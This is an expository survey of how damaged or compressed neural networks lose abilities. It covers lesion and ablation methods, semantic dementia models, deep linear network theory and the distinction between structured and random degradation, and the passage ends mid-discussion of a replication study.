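# Structured and random loss of abilities in damaged neural networks, and what it shows about their concepts

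## What structured and random degradation mean

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, adjusted during training. If someone deletes, changes or rounds off enough weights, the network performs worse, usually losing some abilities while keeping others. Research on these losses borrows from neuropsychology, which learns about the healthy brain from patients who have lost one ability and kept another. Researchers hope that a damaged network's losses will likewise show how the network's knowledge is organised. To learn this, they need to distinguish losses that follow the relations between concepts from losses that do not.

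Suppose two image classifiers, networks that name what a picture shows, each name 100 pictures correctly: 20 birds, 20 fish, 20 fruits, 20 tools and 20 vehicles. A researcher damages both networks, and each then fails on 20 pictures, so both score 80 per cent. One fails on all the birds and nothing else. The other fails on some pictures from every category, with no apparent pattern. If every picture were equally likely to fail, about four of the 20 failures would be birds, and the chance that all 20 would be is roughly one in 5 × 10²⁰. An obvious explanation for the bird failures is that the damage hit internal machinery the network needed to name any bird. Another is that the bird pictures were more at risk than the others, perhaps because they were small and blurred or because the training data held few birds. In that case, the network could lose all of them without ever having had any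 bird machinery.

Real test scores can also hide changes in a model's answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that compressed language models with nearly the same accuracy as the originals had changed many individual answers. Some went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the changes cancelled out in the average. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) found that the pictures on which compressed and uncompressed image classifiers disagree tend to be ones that people also find hard to classify.

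Undamaged networks with equal scores can also differ internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and gives its colour, so the picture shows everything the network does. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred one network over many generations by picking the images they liked. The researchers trained the other until its skull matched, using stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. They then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close one eye, and the result still looked like a skull. In the trained network, every such change distorted the picture in ways that had no evident meaning. These are toy networks,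 and the paper analyses only three pictures in depth, so the comparison shows that such a difference can exist, but not how common it is in large models.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) measures a similar difference. Its networks learned addition modulo 31, and a greedy procedure then repeatedly deleted the neuron whose removal did the most damage, until accuracy fell below half. This took 23 deletions in an ordinary network and 61 in one trained to spread the work over more neurons.

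### Parts of a network, and ways to lose an ability

A neuron here is a unit that adds up the numbers it receives, applies a simple function to the sum and sends the result on. Each connection between neurons has a weight, which multiplies the number passing along it. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from earlier ones. Damage can affect the connections or the neurons themselves, as *Neural Network Degeneration and its Relationship to the Brain* (2020) describes. It can occur during learning, like a learning impairment, or afterwards, like a patient's loss of something they once knew.

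Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each token. Every layer adds to that list in two steps. First, several attention heads working in parallel bring in information from other tokens. Their query and key weights determine which tokens matter, and their value and output weights determine what to copy from them. Then the feed-forward part, or MLP block, processes each token's list separately through a wide bank of neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the running list, or residual stream, as a shared channel that every part reads from and adds to. Because what one part writes can influence any later part, damage may have effects far from where it occurs.

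A concept here is a distinction that a network has learned and uses across many inputs, such as animal versus plant. An ability, or capability, is something the network can do, measured by its score on a set of test items. Networks mostly rely on distributed representation, in which each concept uses many neurons and each neuron serves many concepts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, give one reason why. A model has a fixed number of neurons (835,584 in the feed-forward parts of the language model Llama-2-7B, by their count), and the relations it may have to handle, such as company to chief executive or person to mother, are far too numerous for each to have its own. Even neurons that look specialised may not be especially important. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, reported that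 "cat neurons", which respond only to pictures of cats, were no more important to image classifiers than neurons with a hard-to-interpret mix of responses.

A network that spreads its knowledge across many units often, but not always, shows graceful degradation, meaning that its performance declines gradually as more units fail. *Adaptive control of recurrent neural networks using conceptors* (2024), which mentions the term, also describes a network trained to animate a running stick figure. About half of ten random degradations froze the figure completely.

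Networks lose abilities in four main ways. One is lesioning, in which researchers deliberately damage the weights, neurons, heads or layers of a trained network. An ablation is a lesion that removes a part's contribution entirely by setting it to zero or to an average value. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) trace the practice to Hinton and Shallice, who in 1991 reproduced errors like those of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder, in a small network. The lesions in the 2026 study set each weight of a chosen matrix to zero with a fixed probability, from 25 to 100 per cent. This probability is the severity of the lesion.

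Engineers also damage networks so that they need less memory and computation. Pruning removes weights, neurons or layers, and quantization rounds the weights so that they can be stored with fewer bits. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, can make a network lose abilities that the new data don't exercise. More generally, any later training can cause forgetting, the loss of an earlier ability, because the updates for new material change weights that the old ability relied on. The loss may be shallower than it looks. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a fast suppression of behaviour from a slower change inside the network.

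How much a network forgets also depends on its internal organisation. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, hand-built networks to compute y = |x|, a V-shaped curve, so that changing one weight changes the slope on both sides of zero. They retrained these networks, and ordinary ones that fitted the curve equally well, using only positive values of x, switching to a new slope and back over many cycles. Then they tested the networks on negative values. The hand-built networks forgot substantially less, though too large a change in slope could still break them.

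### Where the damage falls and where the losses fall

After any such damage, a researcher can record how much each test item, category or symptom has worsened in a list called the loss profile. Degradation is structured when the relations between items predict the losses better than item difficulty, item frequency and overall severity do, and the pattern recurs when the damage is repeated. The relation might be a shared category or closeness in meaning, as a robin is closer to a sparrow than to a spanner. The pattern must recur because, with enough categories, some category will look singled out in some run by chance. Degradation is random when the losses show no such pattern beyond difficulty, frequency and severity. Losses that depend only on how rare an item is therefore count as random, even though they can be highly predictable, because they are unrelated to how concepts relate to each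 other.

The terms "structured" and "random" degradation describe the result of damage. The damage itself can also be called random or selective, depending on how someone chose the parts to damage. *Uninformative memories will prevail* (2007), a study of a model memory that stores related concepts, treats random damage as fewer connections per neuron. It warns that damage to a selected group of neurons or synapses is not equivalent to this and could lead to different results. Random damage can cause structured losses, and selective damage can cause random ones.

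Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, tested eight language models on 16 short-answer tasks while damaging them at random. They added noise to the weights, zeroed a random share of them, silenced random feed-forward neurons or deleted random layers. Within a model, the tasks failed in nearly the same order under any two of these kinds of damage (median correlation 0.90). They also failed in largely that order under pruning and quantization, which choose what to change by its effect on sample text (0.875). The order did not hold for long answers, and it was not consistent between models under one quantization method.

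Three things predicted which short answers were lost first: how clearly the intact model preferred the right answer to the best wrong one, how common the answer was in a large collection of text, and how much the model had to write. Random damage therefore produced a strong, recurring pattern, but that pattern is not structured degradation by the definition above, because difficulty, frequency and the form of the test explain much of it. They may not explain all of it. When Wang and Bagci removed the effect of the model's preference for the right answer, the orders in which different models lost the tasks still agreed at 0.678, down from 0.946. But the sixteen tasks are poorly suited to showing whether relations of meaning account for any of the remainder, because they are as unlike as adding numbers and naming capital cities.

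Removing the parts of a model that matter most to one task can harm other tasks almost as much. Li and Subramani searched five models for the attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered most to each of six tasks, and then ablated them. On average, performance on a task fell only 0.7 percentage points more when they removed its own parts than when they removed another task's parts, or 5.4 points more with a different search method. When they searched among single neurons, the gap rose to 29.4 and 26.8 points, respectively. Heads and blocks are coarse units, with a few hundred to about 1,200 per model compared with more than 200,000 neurons, and unrelated tasks use many of the same heads and blocks. In one Llama model, 17 parts belonged to the sets for all six tasks, and 14 of those were MLP blocks.

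The choice of which parts to damage still matters. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) damaged 2 per cent of a model's units at random, and the model's replies were largely coherent. But damaging the 2 per cent most closely tied to a type of aphasia (a loss of language after brain injury) produced distinct faults. Many experiments combine structured and random damage. Roll and colleagues chose which matrix to damage, then damaged weights within it at random. Lesions of attention and feed-forward parts produced at least one symptom in similar shares of responses (56.8 and 59.4 per cent), but the mix of symptoms differed.

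The word "structured" has a different meaning in pruning. Structured pruning removes whole blocks, such as neurons, heads or layers, while unstructured pruning removes scattered single weights. These terms describe what the engineer removes and don't indicate which abilities the network will lose. Wanda, one of the pruning methods that Wang and Bagci tested, removes single weights, but its losses still followed the shared order.

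### Four readings of a loss profile

The network's failure on birds has at least four possible explanations, each with different implications. If a separate part of the network handled birds, someone could remove that ability without harming others. If birds share parts with other animals, removing the ability would also damage other abilities. If birds were just the weakest items, the concern extends to rare knowledge of every kind, such as the uncommon medical diagnoses that Wang and Bagci mention. And if the test or the damage produced the pattern, the network may have lost nothing specific to birds.

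If a network keeps separate concepts in separate parts, some damage should harm its knowledge of birds more than its knowledge of another concept, and other damage should do the reverse. This pattern is called a double dissociation. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, offer strong evidence of this kind. In six language models, they found the 0.1 per cent of neurons most important to each of 46 tasks in language and in formal, social and physical reasoning. Disrupting the neurons for a task lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 per cent on other tasks from the same domain and 2.5 per cent on tasks from other domains. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, likewise found largely separate circuits for linguistic and arithmetic tasks in five models. But both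 studies compare broad domains, and a network could handle grammar and arithmetic in separate parts while still representing birds and fish in heavily overlapping ones.

If concepts instead share parts, and share more of them the closer they are in meaning, the losses should be graded, with answers about bats and perhaps fish getting somewhat worse and answers about spanners hardly changing. Liu and colleagues found partial support for this. Of the 3,000 neurons they linked most closely to the relation between a person and their father, 2,053 were also among the 3,000 for mothers, and switching off the father neurons made answers about mothers worse. (The two sets of questions also concerned many of the same people, which may explain part of the overlap.) Switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Other results fit less well. Removing the neurons for a star's constellation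 worsened answers about which continent a landmark is on, and removing one relation's neurons sometimes improved answers about another. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) also found that lesions that made answers resemble one type of aphasia shared 517 attention heads with lesions that made them resemble another, about three times the number expected by chance. Shared parts seem common, but closeness in meaning predicts the sharing only loosely.

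Difficulty and rarity are the natural baseline explanation because they require no theory of concepts. If the birds were lost only because they were the network's least secure items, other kinds of damage should also remove them first, and equally insecure fish or tools should be lost with them. Wang and Bagci looked only at facts that the intact models got right, and the rarer ones still failed earlier (for capital cities, the median correlation between frequency and survival was 0.42). Patients with semantic dementia, a disease that erodes knowledge of words and things, also lose unfamiliar items first. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a related finding by Proskurina and colleagues that quantization to 4 bits does disproportionate harm on items where the full model already had low confidence.

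The remaining possibility is that the apparent pattern of loss is an artefact of the test. In one of Wang and Bagci's formats, the model had to write its answer twice, separated by a comma. At intermediate damage, 83 per cent of the errors in that format broke the template, and 79 per cent of those still contained the correct answer. A strict marker would therefore have recorded lost knowledge where the model had mostly lost the ability to follow the format. Wang and Bagci also recomputed 13 published rankings of which tasks are most fragile, correcting for lucky guesses or comparing tasks within one answer format. In nine of them, the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed.

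The way a network is damaged can also make the results misleading. After an ablation, later parts of the network may partly compensate for the missing one. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) explains that this self-repair can lead researchers to underestimate how much the missing part mattered and to misattribute what it did. Setting weights to zero can also put a model into states that never occurred in training. Roll and colleagues checked for this problem by using average values instead of zeros, and the results were very similar. For the lost birds, the corresponding checks would be to have the network choose between just two names for each picture, and to repeat the damage with averages instead of zeros.

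## Predicting how a network's knowledge should break down

After a damaged network loses the ability to recognise birds, a researcher can easily find a description that fits the loss. Birds are animals, they fly, most are small, and photographs often show them against the sky. Suppose the researcher tries 20 such groupings, each independent of the others and each with a 5 per cent chance of matching purely accidental losses. The chance that at least one will match is 64 per cent. If the researcher names a single grouping before damaging the network, the chance of an accidental match is only 5 per cent. It also helps to base the prediction on the network's training data, and not just on earlier losses, because a match then gives some explanation of the pattern.

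The clearest predictions about how a network's knowledge should break down concern knowledge that forms a hierarchy, such as animal, bird and canary. They came from attempts to explain a disease.

### Semantic dementia

In semantic dementia, the front of the temporal lobes wastes away on both sides of the brain. Patients gradually lose their knowledge of what words mean and what objects are, whether a test uses words or pictures, while perception, reasoning and grammar stay near normal until late in the disease. Besides the greater risk to unfamiliar items, *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* describes two patterns in the loss. Patients keep typical items and properties longer than atypical ones, so a patient may know that a camel has a mouth but not that it has a hump. They also lose specific concepts, such as robin, before general ones, such as bird.

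Researchers have known about the last of these from the beginning. In 1975 Elizabeth Warrington described three patients who probably had the disease, and according to *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology*, they lost the more specific features of meaning before the more general ones. McClelland, Rogers and colleagues, in *Semantic Cognition*, compare this decline to child development in reverse, since children's concepts become more differentiated with age while patients' concepts become less so. Both groups also mistakenly attribute properties to objects that don't have them.

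### A network that breaks down like a patient

Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2004), in *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory*, built a network to explain this order. It had separate groups of neurons for an object's name, its visual features and the things people say about it, all connected in both directions to one hidden layer. The network learned 48 birds, mammals, fruits, vehicles, household objects and tools. Rogers and colleagues designed the features to match lists and drawings by healthy people, in which animals share many features with each other and artefacts share few. Given a picture, a name or a description, the network had to fill in the rest. Activity circulated until it settled into a stable pattern, called an attractor, and similar objects came to have similar attractors.

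The researchers then removed a random share of the connections, without retraining the network, and compared its errors with those of 15 patients over 57 naming sessions. In both cases, wrong names from the right domain (such as one animal's name for another) became more common at first and then rarer. Failures to give any name kept increasing, and names that were correct but too general also kept increasing, to a lesser degree. The network and the patients rarely gave an animal the name of an artefact.

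Slight damage should affect specific names more than general descriptions, because a specific name is right for a smaller range of hidden patterns. The patterns for "zebra" are next to those for horses and other animals, so a small shift can make the network answer "horse" or give no name at all. "Living thing" is right for the whole region that the animals occupy, so the pattern has to shift much further before the network gets that wrong.

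Rogers and colleagues knew about most of these symptoms before they built the network, so reproducing them is a fairly weak test. Their prediction about fruit is a better one. People describe fruits and artefacts differently, but the two look alike in drawings because both tend to have simple shapes with few parts. The trained network therefore placed fruits closer to artefacts than to animals. If similarity governs the losses, damage should reverse the usual order for fruit, making the broad question (living or man-made?) harder than the narrow one (land animal, air creature, or fruit and vegetable?). A simple rule that general knowledge outlasts specific knowledge would predict the opposite. When patients sorted pictures, the most impaired did no better than chance on the broad question and made almost no mistakes on the narrow one, as the network's similarities predicted. The results for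 written words were less clear, partly because few severely impaired patients had taken that test.

The network's own breakdown has proved harder to reproduce. Guest and Cooper (2012), in *Semantic Cognition*, rebuilt the network from its published description, using training patterns with the same statistics. Their version learned normally but broke down differently when damaged. With 10 to 70 per cent of its connections removed, its most common naming error was confusing animals with artefacts, which patients almost never do. It also lost the ability to sort pictures into broad domains, which patients keep until late. Changing the threshold at which an answer counted didn't improve the match.

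Guest and Cooper suspect that the original result depended on some unreported detail, such as the exact learning algorithm, or on the network's random starting weights. Rogers and colleagues damaged their trained network 100 times at each level of severity in the naming test, but repeated damage to one network cannot show whether another would break down the same way. Guest and Cooper therefore recommend testing several separately trained networks. Their failure to reproduce the result also shows that a hierarchy in the training data doesn't guarantee an orderly breakdown.

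### The deep linear network

It is hard to tell which part of a simulation like this produced the result. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has one input neuron for each item, one output neuron for each feature, and a hidden layer in between. Every neuron passes on the weighted sum of its inputs unchanged, which makes the network linear. If the matrix W¹ holds the weights into the hidden layer and W² holds the weights out of it, the output for an item x is W²W¹x. A single matrix could produce the same outputs, but a network with two layers of weights learns differently.

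The theory starts from a table that records which items have which features. A standard operation called singular value decomposition rewrites any such table as a sum of modes:

table = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode is one independent pattern in the link between items and features. The list v places every item along a distinction, such as one with animals at one end and plants at the other. The list u gives the features that go with each end. The singular value s measures the pattern's strength and is large when many items and features line up with the distinction. Broad distinctions usually have larger singular values because they involve more of the table. For example, animal versus plant divides all the items, while canary versus salmon concerns only two.

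Saxe and colleagues show that if the weights start out small and random and change slowly, each mode grows almost independently of the others. Its current strength, a, increases at a rate proportional to a(s − a), so it grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at s. This takes about (τ/s) ln(s/ε), where τ depends on the learning rate and ε is the mode's tiny initial strength. Apart from the logarithm, a mode that is twice as strong takes half as long. The network therefore learns to separate animals from plants first, then birds from fish, and only later one bird from another. With a single layer of weights, the time is τ ln(s/ε), so the network learns all the modes at nearly the same time.

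### Four items and seven features

Saxe and colleagues ran one of their simulations on a table of the following form. The calculations below are an illustration and don't come from any of the papers.

| Feature | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
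| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The singular values can be found by counting the features that the items share. Each item has three features, and it shares two of them with its neighbour on the same branch and one with each item on the other branch. For the mode that treats all four items alike, these counts sum to 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. For animal versus plant, the items on the other branch count negatively, which gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. Canary versus salmon involves only those two items, which gives 3 − 2 = 1, and oak versus rose also gives 1. The singular values are the square roots of these numbers, √7 (about 2.65), √3 (about 1.73), 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 12, which is also the number of ones in the table, so each square measures how much of the table its mode accounts for.

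If every mode starts at a strength of 0.001, the learning times are about 3.0τ for what all the items have in common, 4.3τ for animal versus plant and 6.9τ for the two fine distinctions. Between these times, the network makes temporary errors. When it has learned only the first mode, its output for "salmon flies" is 0.25. After it learns animal versus plant, the output rises to 0.5, because half of the animals in its training data can fly. The output falls to zero only when the network learns to tell canary from salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to some children's false belief that worms have bones.

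Suppose the trained network has 16 hidden neurons and we delete eight at random. Each mode is spread across all the neurons in an arbitrary mixture, and the output is the sum of the neurons' contributions. Deleting half the neurons therefore halves every mode on average, from the broadest to the finest, so the network's outputs for canary all shrink together, as the second row of the next table shows.

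Retraining changes this. A network with two hidden neurons can represent only two modes, and its total error is smallest when it keeps the two strongest. Training that reaches this minimum keeps both what all the items share and the distinction between animals and plants, but loses the rest.

| Outputs for canary | grows | moves | flies | swims | has roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
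| Half the neurons deleted, average result | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Two neurons left, retrained | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One neuron left, retrained | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With two neurons left, the network's outputs for salmon and canary are identical, as are its outputs for the two plants, but it still separates animals from plants perfectly. With one neuron left, its outputs are the same for all four items.

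Retraining also delays the losses. Without it, the outputs contain errors from the first deletion. A network that retrains fully after each deletion can lose 12 of its 16 neurons without making any errors, because four neurons are enough for four modes. With only three neurons, it loses part of the fine distinctions. The distinction among animals and the one among plants are equally strong, so the theory cannot predict which will be affected.

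Rarity could explain some of this, regardless of how the items are related. "Moves" is true of two items and "flies" of only one, so a theory that the rarest features disappear first would also predict that "flies" goes before "moves". It would not predict that the damaged network attributes swimming to the canary but not bark. False features shared with close relatives are therefore better evidence of structured degradation than the order of the losses. Rogers and colleagues found similar errors when patients drew objects from memory. The patients left out an object's distinctive features and added ones that its relatives have, such as four legs on a swan.

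### What happened when neurons were deleted

In *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia*, Jarvis, Klar and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on a deep linear network that had learned a larger hierarchy. After training, they deleted hidden neurons step by step until none remained. They did this once without retraining and once with retraining after each deletion, for example for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). They repeated both versions with ReLU neurons in the hidden layer, which pass on positive sums and turn negative ones into zero.

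The table gives the error for the broadest features (level 1) and the finest (level 4), as a percentage of an untrained network's error.

| Network | Retraining after each deletion | Level 1 error | Level 4 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | 58.25% | 79.88% |
| Linear | 200 epochs | 0% | 62.50% |
| ReLU | none | 51.50% | 84.50% |
| ReLU | 200 epochs | 2.75% | 62.50% |

With retraining, the network lost fine features before broad ones, as patients do. As it lost more neurons, it began to confuse broader categories, and its outputs for the finest features fell to nearly zero. The breakdown became orderly because retraining repaired the broad level almost completely but reduced the error at the fine level (level 4) only a little.

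Jarvis and colleagues say that without retraining the network loses information at all levels at once. The broad features do suffer too, but the losses are not equal. If every mode shrank by the same share, the two errors would match, but they differ by almost 22 percentage points in the linear network and by 33 points in the ReLU network.

A likely reason is that random deletion also mixes the modes. The modes share neurons and stay separate only because the overlaps between them cancel out when every neuron is present. When some neurons are missing, part of each mode leaks into the others. A leak from a strong mode does little harm to another strong one but can swamp a weak one. In the four-item example, with exactly eight of the 16 neurons deleted, halving alone would leave a squared error of 25 per cent in every mode. Mixing raises the average to about 30 per cent for the common mode,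 32 per cent for animal versus plant and 36 per cent for each fine distinction. These differences are in the same direction as the ones Jarvis and colleagues found, but much smaller. The sizes are not directly comparable, because the networks learned different hierarchies and the paper doesn't state how many neurons were missing for the reported figures.

Familiarity also affected the retrained network. When Jarvis and colleagues presented half of the items twice as often during retraining, the network began to give the features of the frequent items to the rare ones. Patients do something similar when they call every animal of a certain size a dog.

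### Different routes to an orderly breakdown

Jarvis and colleagues suggest that patients lose fine distinctions first because the brain keeps relearning as it shrinks, not because of the shrinkage itself. Their experiment shows only that relearning can produce this order. Rogers and colleagues got the same order without retraining, although Guest and Cooper could not reproduce it. Differences between the two groups' networks could explain why Rogers and colleagues did not need retraining. Their 2004 network had attractors, which pull a damaged pattern towards that of a similar object, and a name or drawn feature counted only if its neuron's activity passed 0.5. The 2025 networks of Jarvis and colleagues had neither attractors nor this threshold, and the paper limits its claim that relearning is necessary to networks with linear outputs.

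The test can also produce an orderly breakdown. In the four-item example, the Euclidean distance between the outputs for canary and salmon is 1.41, and the distance between those for canary and oak is 2. If damage halves every output, these distances fall to 0.71 and 1. Suppose the network has to match an output to one of two pictures, and each output carries a fixed amount of random noise. It will confuse canary with salmon more often than canary with oak, even though the damage weakened all its knowledge by the same proportion.

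If a damaged network loses fine distinctions before broad ones, the damaged parts didn't necessarily hold the fine distinctions. Retraining may have produced that order, because it uses the remaining capacity for the strongest patterns in the data. Engineers often retrain a network after pruning it, and they usually measure its abilities only at the end. To separate the effects of damage and retraining, a researcher would need to measure the losses right after the damage and again after the retraining.

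### The limits of linear models

Saxe and colleagues list dementia in damaged networks, along with anything that depends on context, among the phenomena that need more complex, nonlinear processing, and they do not claim that their theory covers damage. A linear network responds to two inputs together by adding up its responses to each, so it cannot represent one word changing the meaning of another, which happens constantly in language models. The ReLU results suggest that the effect of retraining doesn't depend on a strictly linear hidden layer, but the ReLU network was small, had linear outputs and learned a tidy artificial hierarchy.

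The formula for learning times doesn't apply to retraining, because it assumes that the network starts with almost no knowledge. Saxe and colleagues warn that learning can follow a very different course when a network starts with a good deal of knowledge, as a damaged network usually does. The theory can still predict which modes a fully retrained network will end up with, but not how quickly each one recovers or what the network will look like if retraining stops early.

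Broad distinctions do not always have the largest singular values. Saxe and colleagues construct hierarchies in which neighbouring groups have opposite features, rather than merely different ones, and the middle or lower levels have the largest values. Some features also cut across the hierarchy, as male and female do among animals. In such cases the theory still predicts that the strongest modes will survive retraining, but these may not be the broad categories a person would expect.

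Frequency further complicates the prediction, because items that appear more often in training have more influence on the singular values that drive learning. In the four-item example, every item appears equally often, so the order of the modes depends only on which features the items share. In ordinary training data, a mode can be strong because its items are closely related or because they are common, and only the first would make the losses structured. To predict structured losses in a real network, a researcher would have to calculate the singular values with every item weighted equally, then check whether they predict the losses better than frequency does.

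## Choosing a way to damage the network

Before testing a prediction about what a network will lose, a researcher has to choose how to damage it. Severing connections, removing neurons and adding noise all make a network perform worse, and people who model brain damage have mostly assumed that the choice doesn't matter. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) tested this assumption in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* and found that the choice can determine whether a network loses more of its knowledge of animals or of artefacts.

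### Damaging the weights

The most direct method is to sever connections at random. If W is a matrix of weights and s is the severity, the damaged matrix is

W′ = W ⊙ M, where each entry of M is 1 with probability 1 − s and 0 otherwise.

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplying entry by entry, so each weight either stays unchanged or becomes zero. On average, the weighted sum that reaches each neuron shrinks to 1 − s times its original value. Dropout, a training method that also switches off random parts of a network, compensates by dividing the remaining values by 1 − s. Roll and colleagues left that step out of their lesions because it would have strengthened the undamaged connections. Severing therefore removes particular connections and also weakens the overall signal. It suits questions about how many connections a network can lose.

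Removing neurons uses the same kind of mask, but with one draw per neuron instead of one per connection:

h′ = m ⊙ h,

where h lists the neurons' activations, meaning the numbers they pass on. This is equivalent to severing all of a neuron's outgoing connections at once. All other connections stay as they were, but whatever the removed neuron contributed is gone everywhere. This method is useful for finding out how far other neurons can cover for missing ones.

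Noise leaves every connection in place and changes its strength. Additive Gaussian noise gives

W′ = W + E, where each entry of E comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Weak connections suffer most from this. Noise of 0.1 can cancel a weight of 0.1 but changes a weight of 2 by only 5 per cent. Multiplicative noise changes each weight in proportion to its size:

w′ = w(1 + ε), where ε comes from the same kind of distribution.

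Weights of zero stay at zero, so this version adds no new connections. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues used it on LLaVA, a model that can name pictures, in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (2026). They preferred it to pruning or zeroing because they could increase it gradually and apply it one layer at a time, and because they thought it made signals noisier while preserving the statistical structure of the activations.

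But strong noise can change a weight's sign, turning excitation into inhibition or the reverse. Yang and colleagues used noise levels from 1.1 to 2.0. If those are values of σ, as their formula suggests, between 18 and 31 per cent of the affected weights changed sign.

Scaling multiplies all the weights by the same number:

W′ = cW, with c between 0 and 1.

Scaling multiplies all the connection weights by the same number c, between 0 and 1, so the proportions between them stay intact. In the two-layer linear network of the previous section, scaling both layers multiplies every output by c², so all the modes shrink by the same proportion. In a nonlinear network the effect is less even. Researchers normally leave the bias weights, which set each neuron's firing threshold, unchanged, so the inputs shrink while the thresholds stay the same. Scaling is a natural way to model a general weakening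 of signals, and modellers have used an equivalent change to imitate disturbed neuromodulation, the chemical adjustment of how strongly neurons respond.

Researchers can also scramble a part instead of silencing it. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* compares zeroing a unit's output to replacing its weights with random values between −a and a, where a = √(6/(n_in + n_out)) and n_in and n_out are the unit's numbers of inputs and outputs. A scrambled unit still sends signals, but they no longer mean anything.

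### Damaging the activations

The alternative is to disturb the activations while the network runs and leave the weights unchanged, for example by adding noise, h′ = h + ε, with new values drawn each time. The network can then make a different error each time it sees the same picture, whereas weight noise stays fixed after the damage and so affects that picture the same way every time. Guest and colleagues therefore suggest weight noise for modelling patients who tend to give the same answer each time they see an item.

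The other way is to replace an activation altogether. If h(x) is a part's activation for input x, the usual replacements are:

- zero: h(x) → 0
- the mean: h(x) → the average of h over a reference set of inputs
- a resampled value: h(x) → h(x′), where x′ is another input picked at random

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for canary and salmon and 3 for oak and rose. Setting it to zero removes the difference between animals and plants, but also removes the neuron's normal level of activity, which later layers may rely on. Setting it to the mean, 4, removes the difference and keeps roughly the normal level. Resampling, which replaces the activation with the one from another input, always gives a value the neuron actually produces, but it may give the canary the oak's 3, which passes false information to later layers.

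The reference set matters too. If the researcher averages over animals only, the replacement value is 5, and the canary and salmon are unaffected. Someone who tested only animals would conclude that the neuron plays no part in telling animals from plants. To find out whether a part helps to separate two categories, the researcher has to average over both.

All these replacements help show what information a part supplies. Removing one chosen concept also requires deciding which part to damage, and the formulas don't determine that.

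### How much damage, and how many times

Researchers need to test a range of severities because they can easily miss the pattern of losses if they test only one. Roll and colleagues found many symptoms after damaging single layers in models with about a billion weights, but detected none after ablating parts of single layers in a model with seven billion. If the damage is so severe that a network fails every item, there is no pattern to interpret. The kind of error can also change as the damage increases, as it did in Rogers and colleagues' network.

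Random lesions also need to be repeated, because two lesions of equal severity damage different weights. Yang and colleagues tested 185 pictures under every combination of 40 layers, 10 proportions of damaged units and 10 noise levels, with 50 random draws for each, making 37 million naming attempts. The reliability between odd- and even-numbered draws was above 0.998, so their averages are very unlikely to depend on a few unusual draws. But all 50 draws damaged the same trained model, and another network may behave differently, as Guest and Cooper's failed reproduction of 2012 showed.

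Roll and colleagues had too many conditions to draw several masks for each, so they used one mask for most partial lesions. Checks with other masks supported their main results, though simple features of the text varied a good deal from mask to mask. Complete lesions avoid this variation because there is only one way to remove everything.

Different kinds of damage are also hard to compare, because no amount of noise is obviously equivalent to severing 20 per cent of the connections. One solution is to match lesions by their effects. In part of their study, Roll and colleagues paired lesions that shifted the model's next-token predictions by similar amounts.

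### Animals, artefacts and the choice of damage

The best evidence that the kind of damage matters comes from the semantic network that Rogers and colleagues introduced in 2004. Lambon Ralph and colleagues later used it to explain a difference between two diseases. Patients with semantic dementia usually lose knowledge of animals and artefacts about equally, while survivors of herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain, often lose more of their knowledge of living things. They proposed that the type of damage caused this difference, rather than its location. When they severed connections, the network lost knowledge of both categories about equally. When they added noise to the weights, it lost more knowledge of animals. They described severing as "dimming" the network's knowledge and noise as "distorting" it. Distortion should be worse for animals because they share many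 features and are easily confused.

Guest and colleagues tried to replicate this with two training sets, each with 48 items and 216 features. One came with a public software version of the network, and they generated the other from the statistical template that Rogers and colleagues had published. Lambon Ralph and colleagues had used a different set, but both of these had the properties that were supposed to matter, with animals resembling each other more than artefacts do.

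They trained 20 networks on each set and damaged every network ten times at each level of severity. They used four kinds of damage: severing connections, adding uniform noise to the weights, removing neurons and scaling the weights. Then they gave each network the visual features of an object and checked whether it produced the right name.

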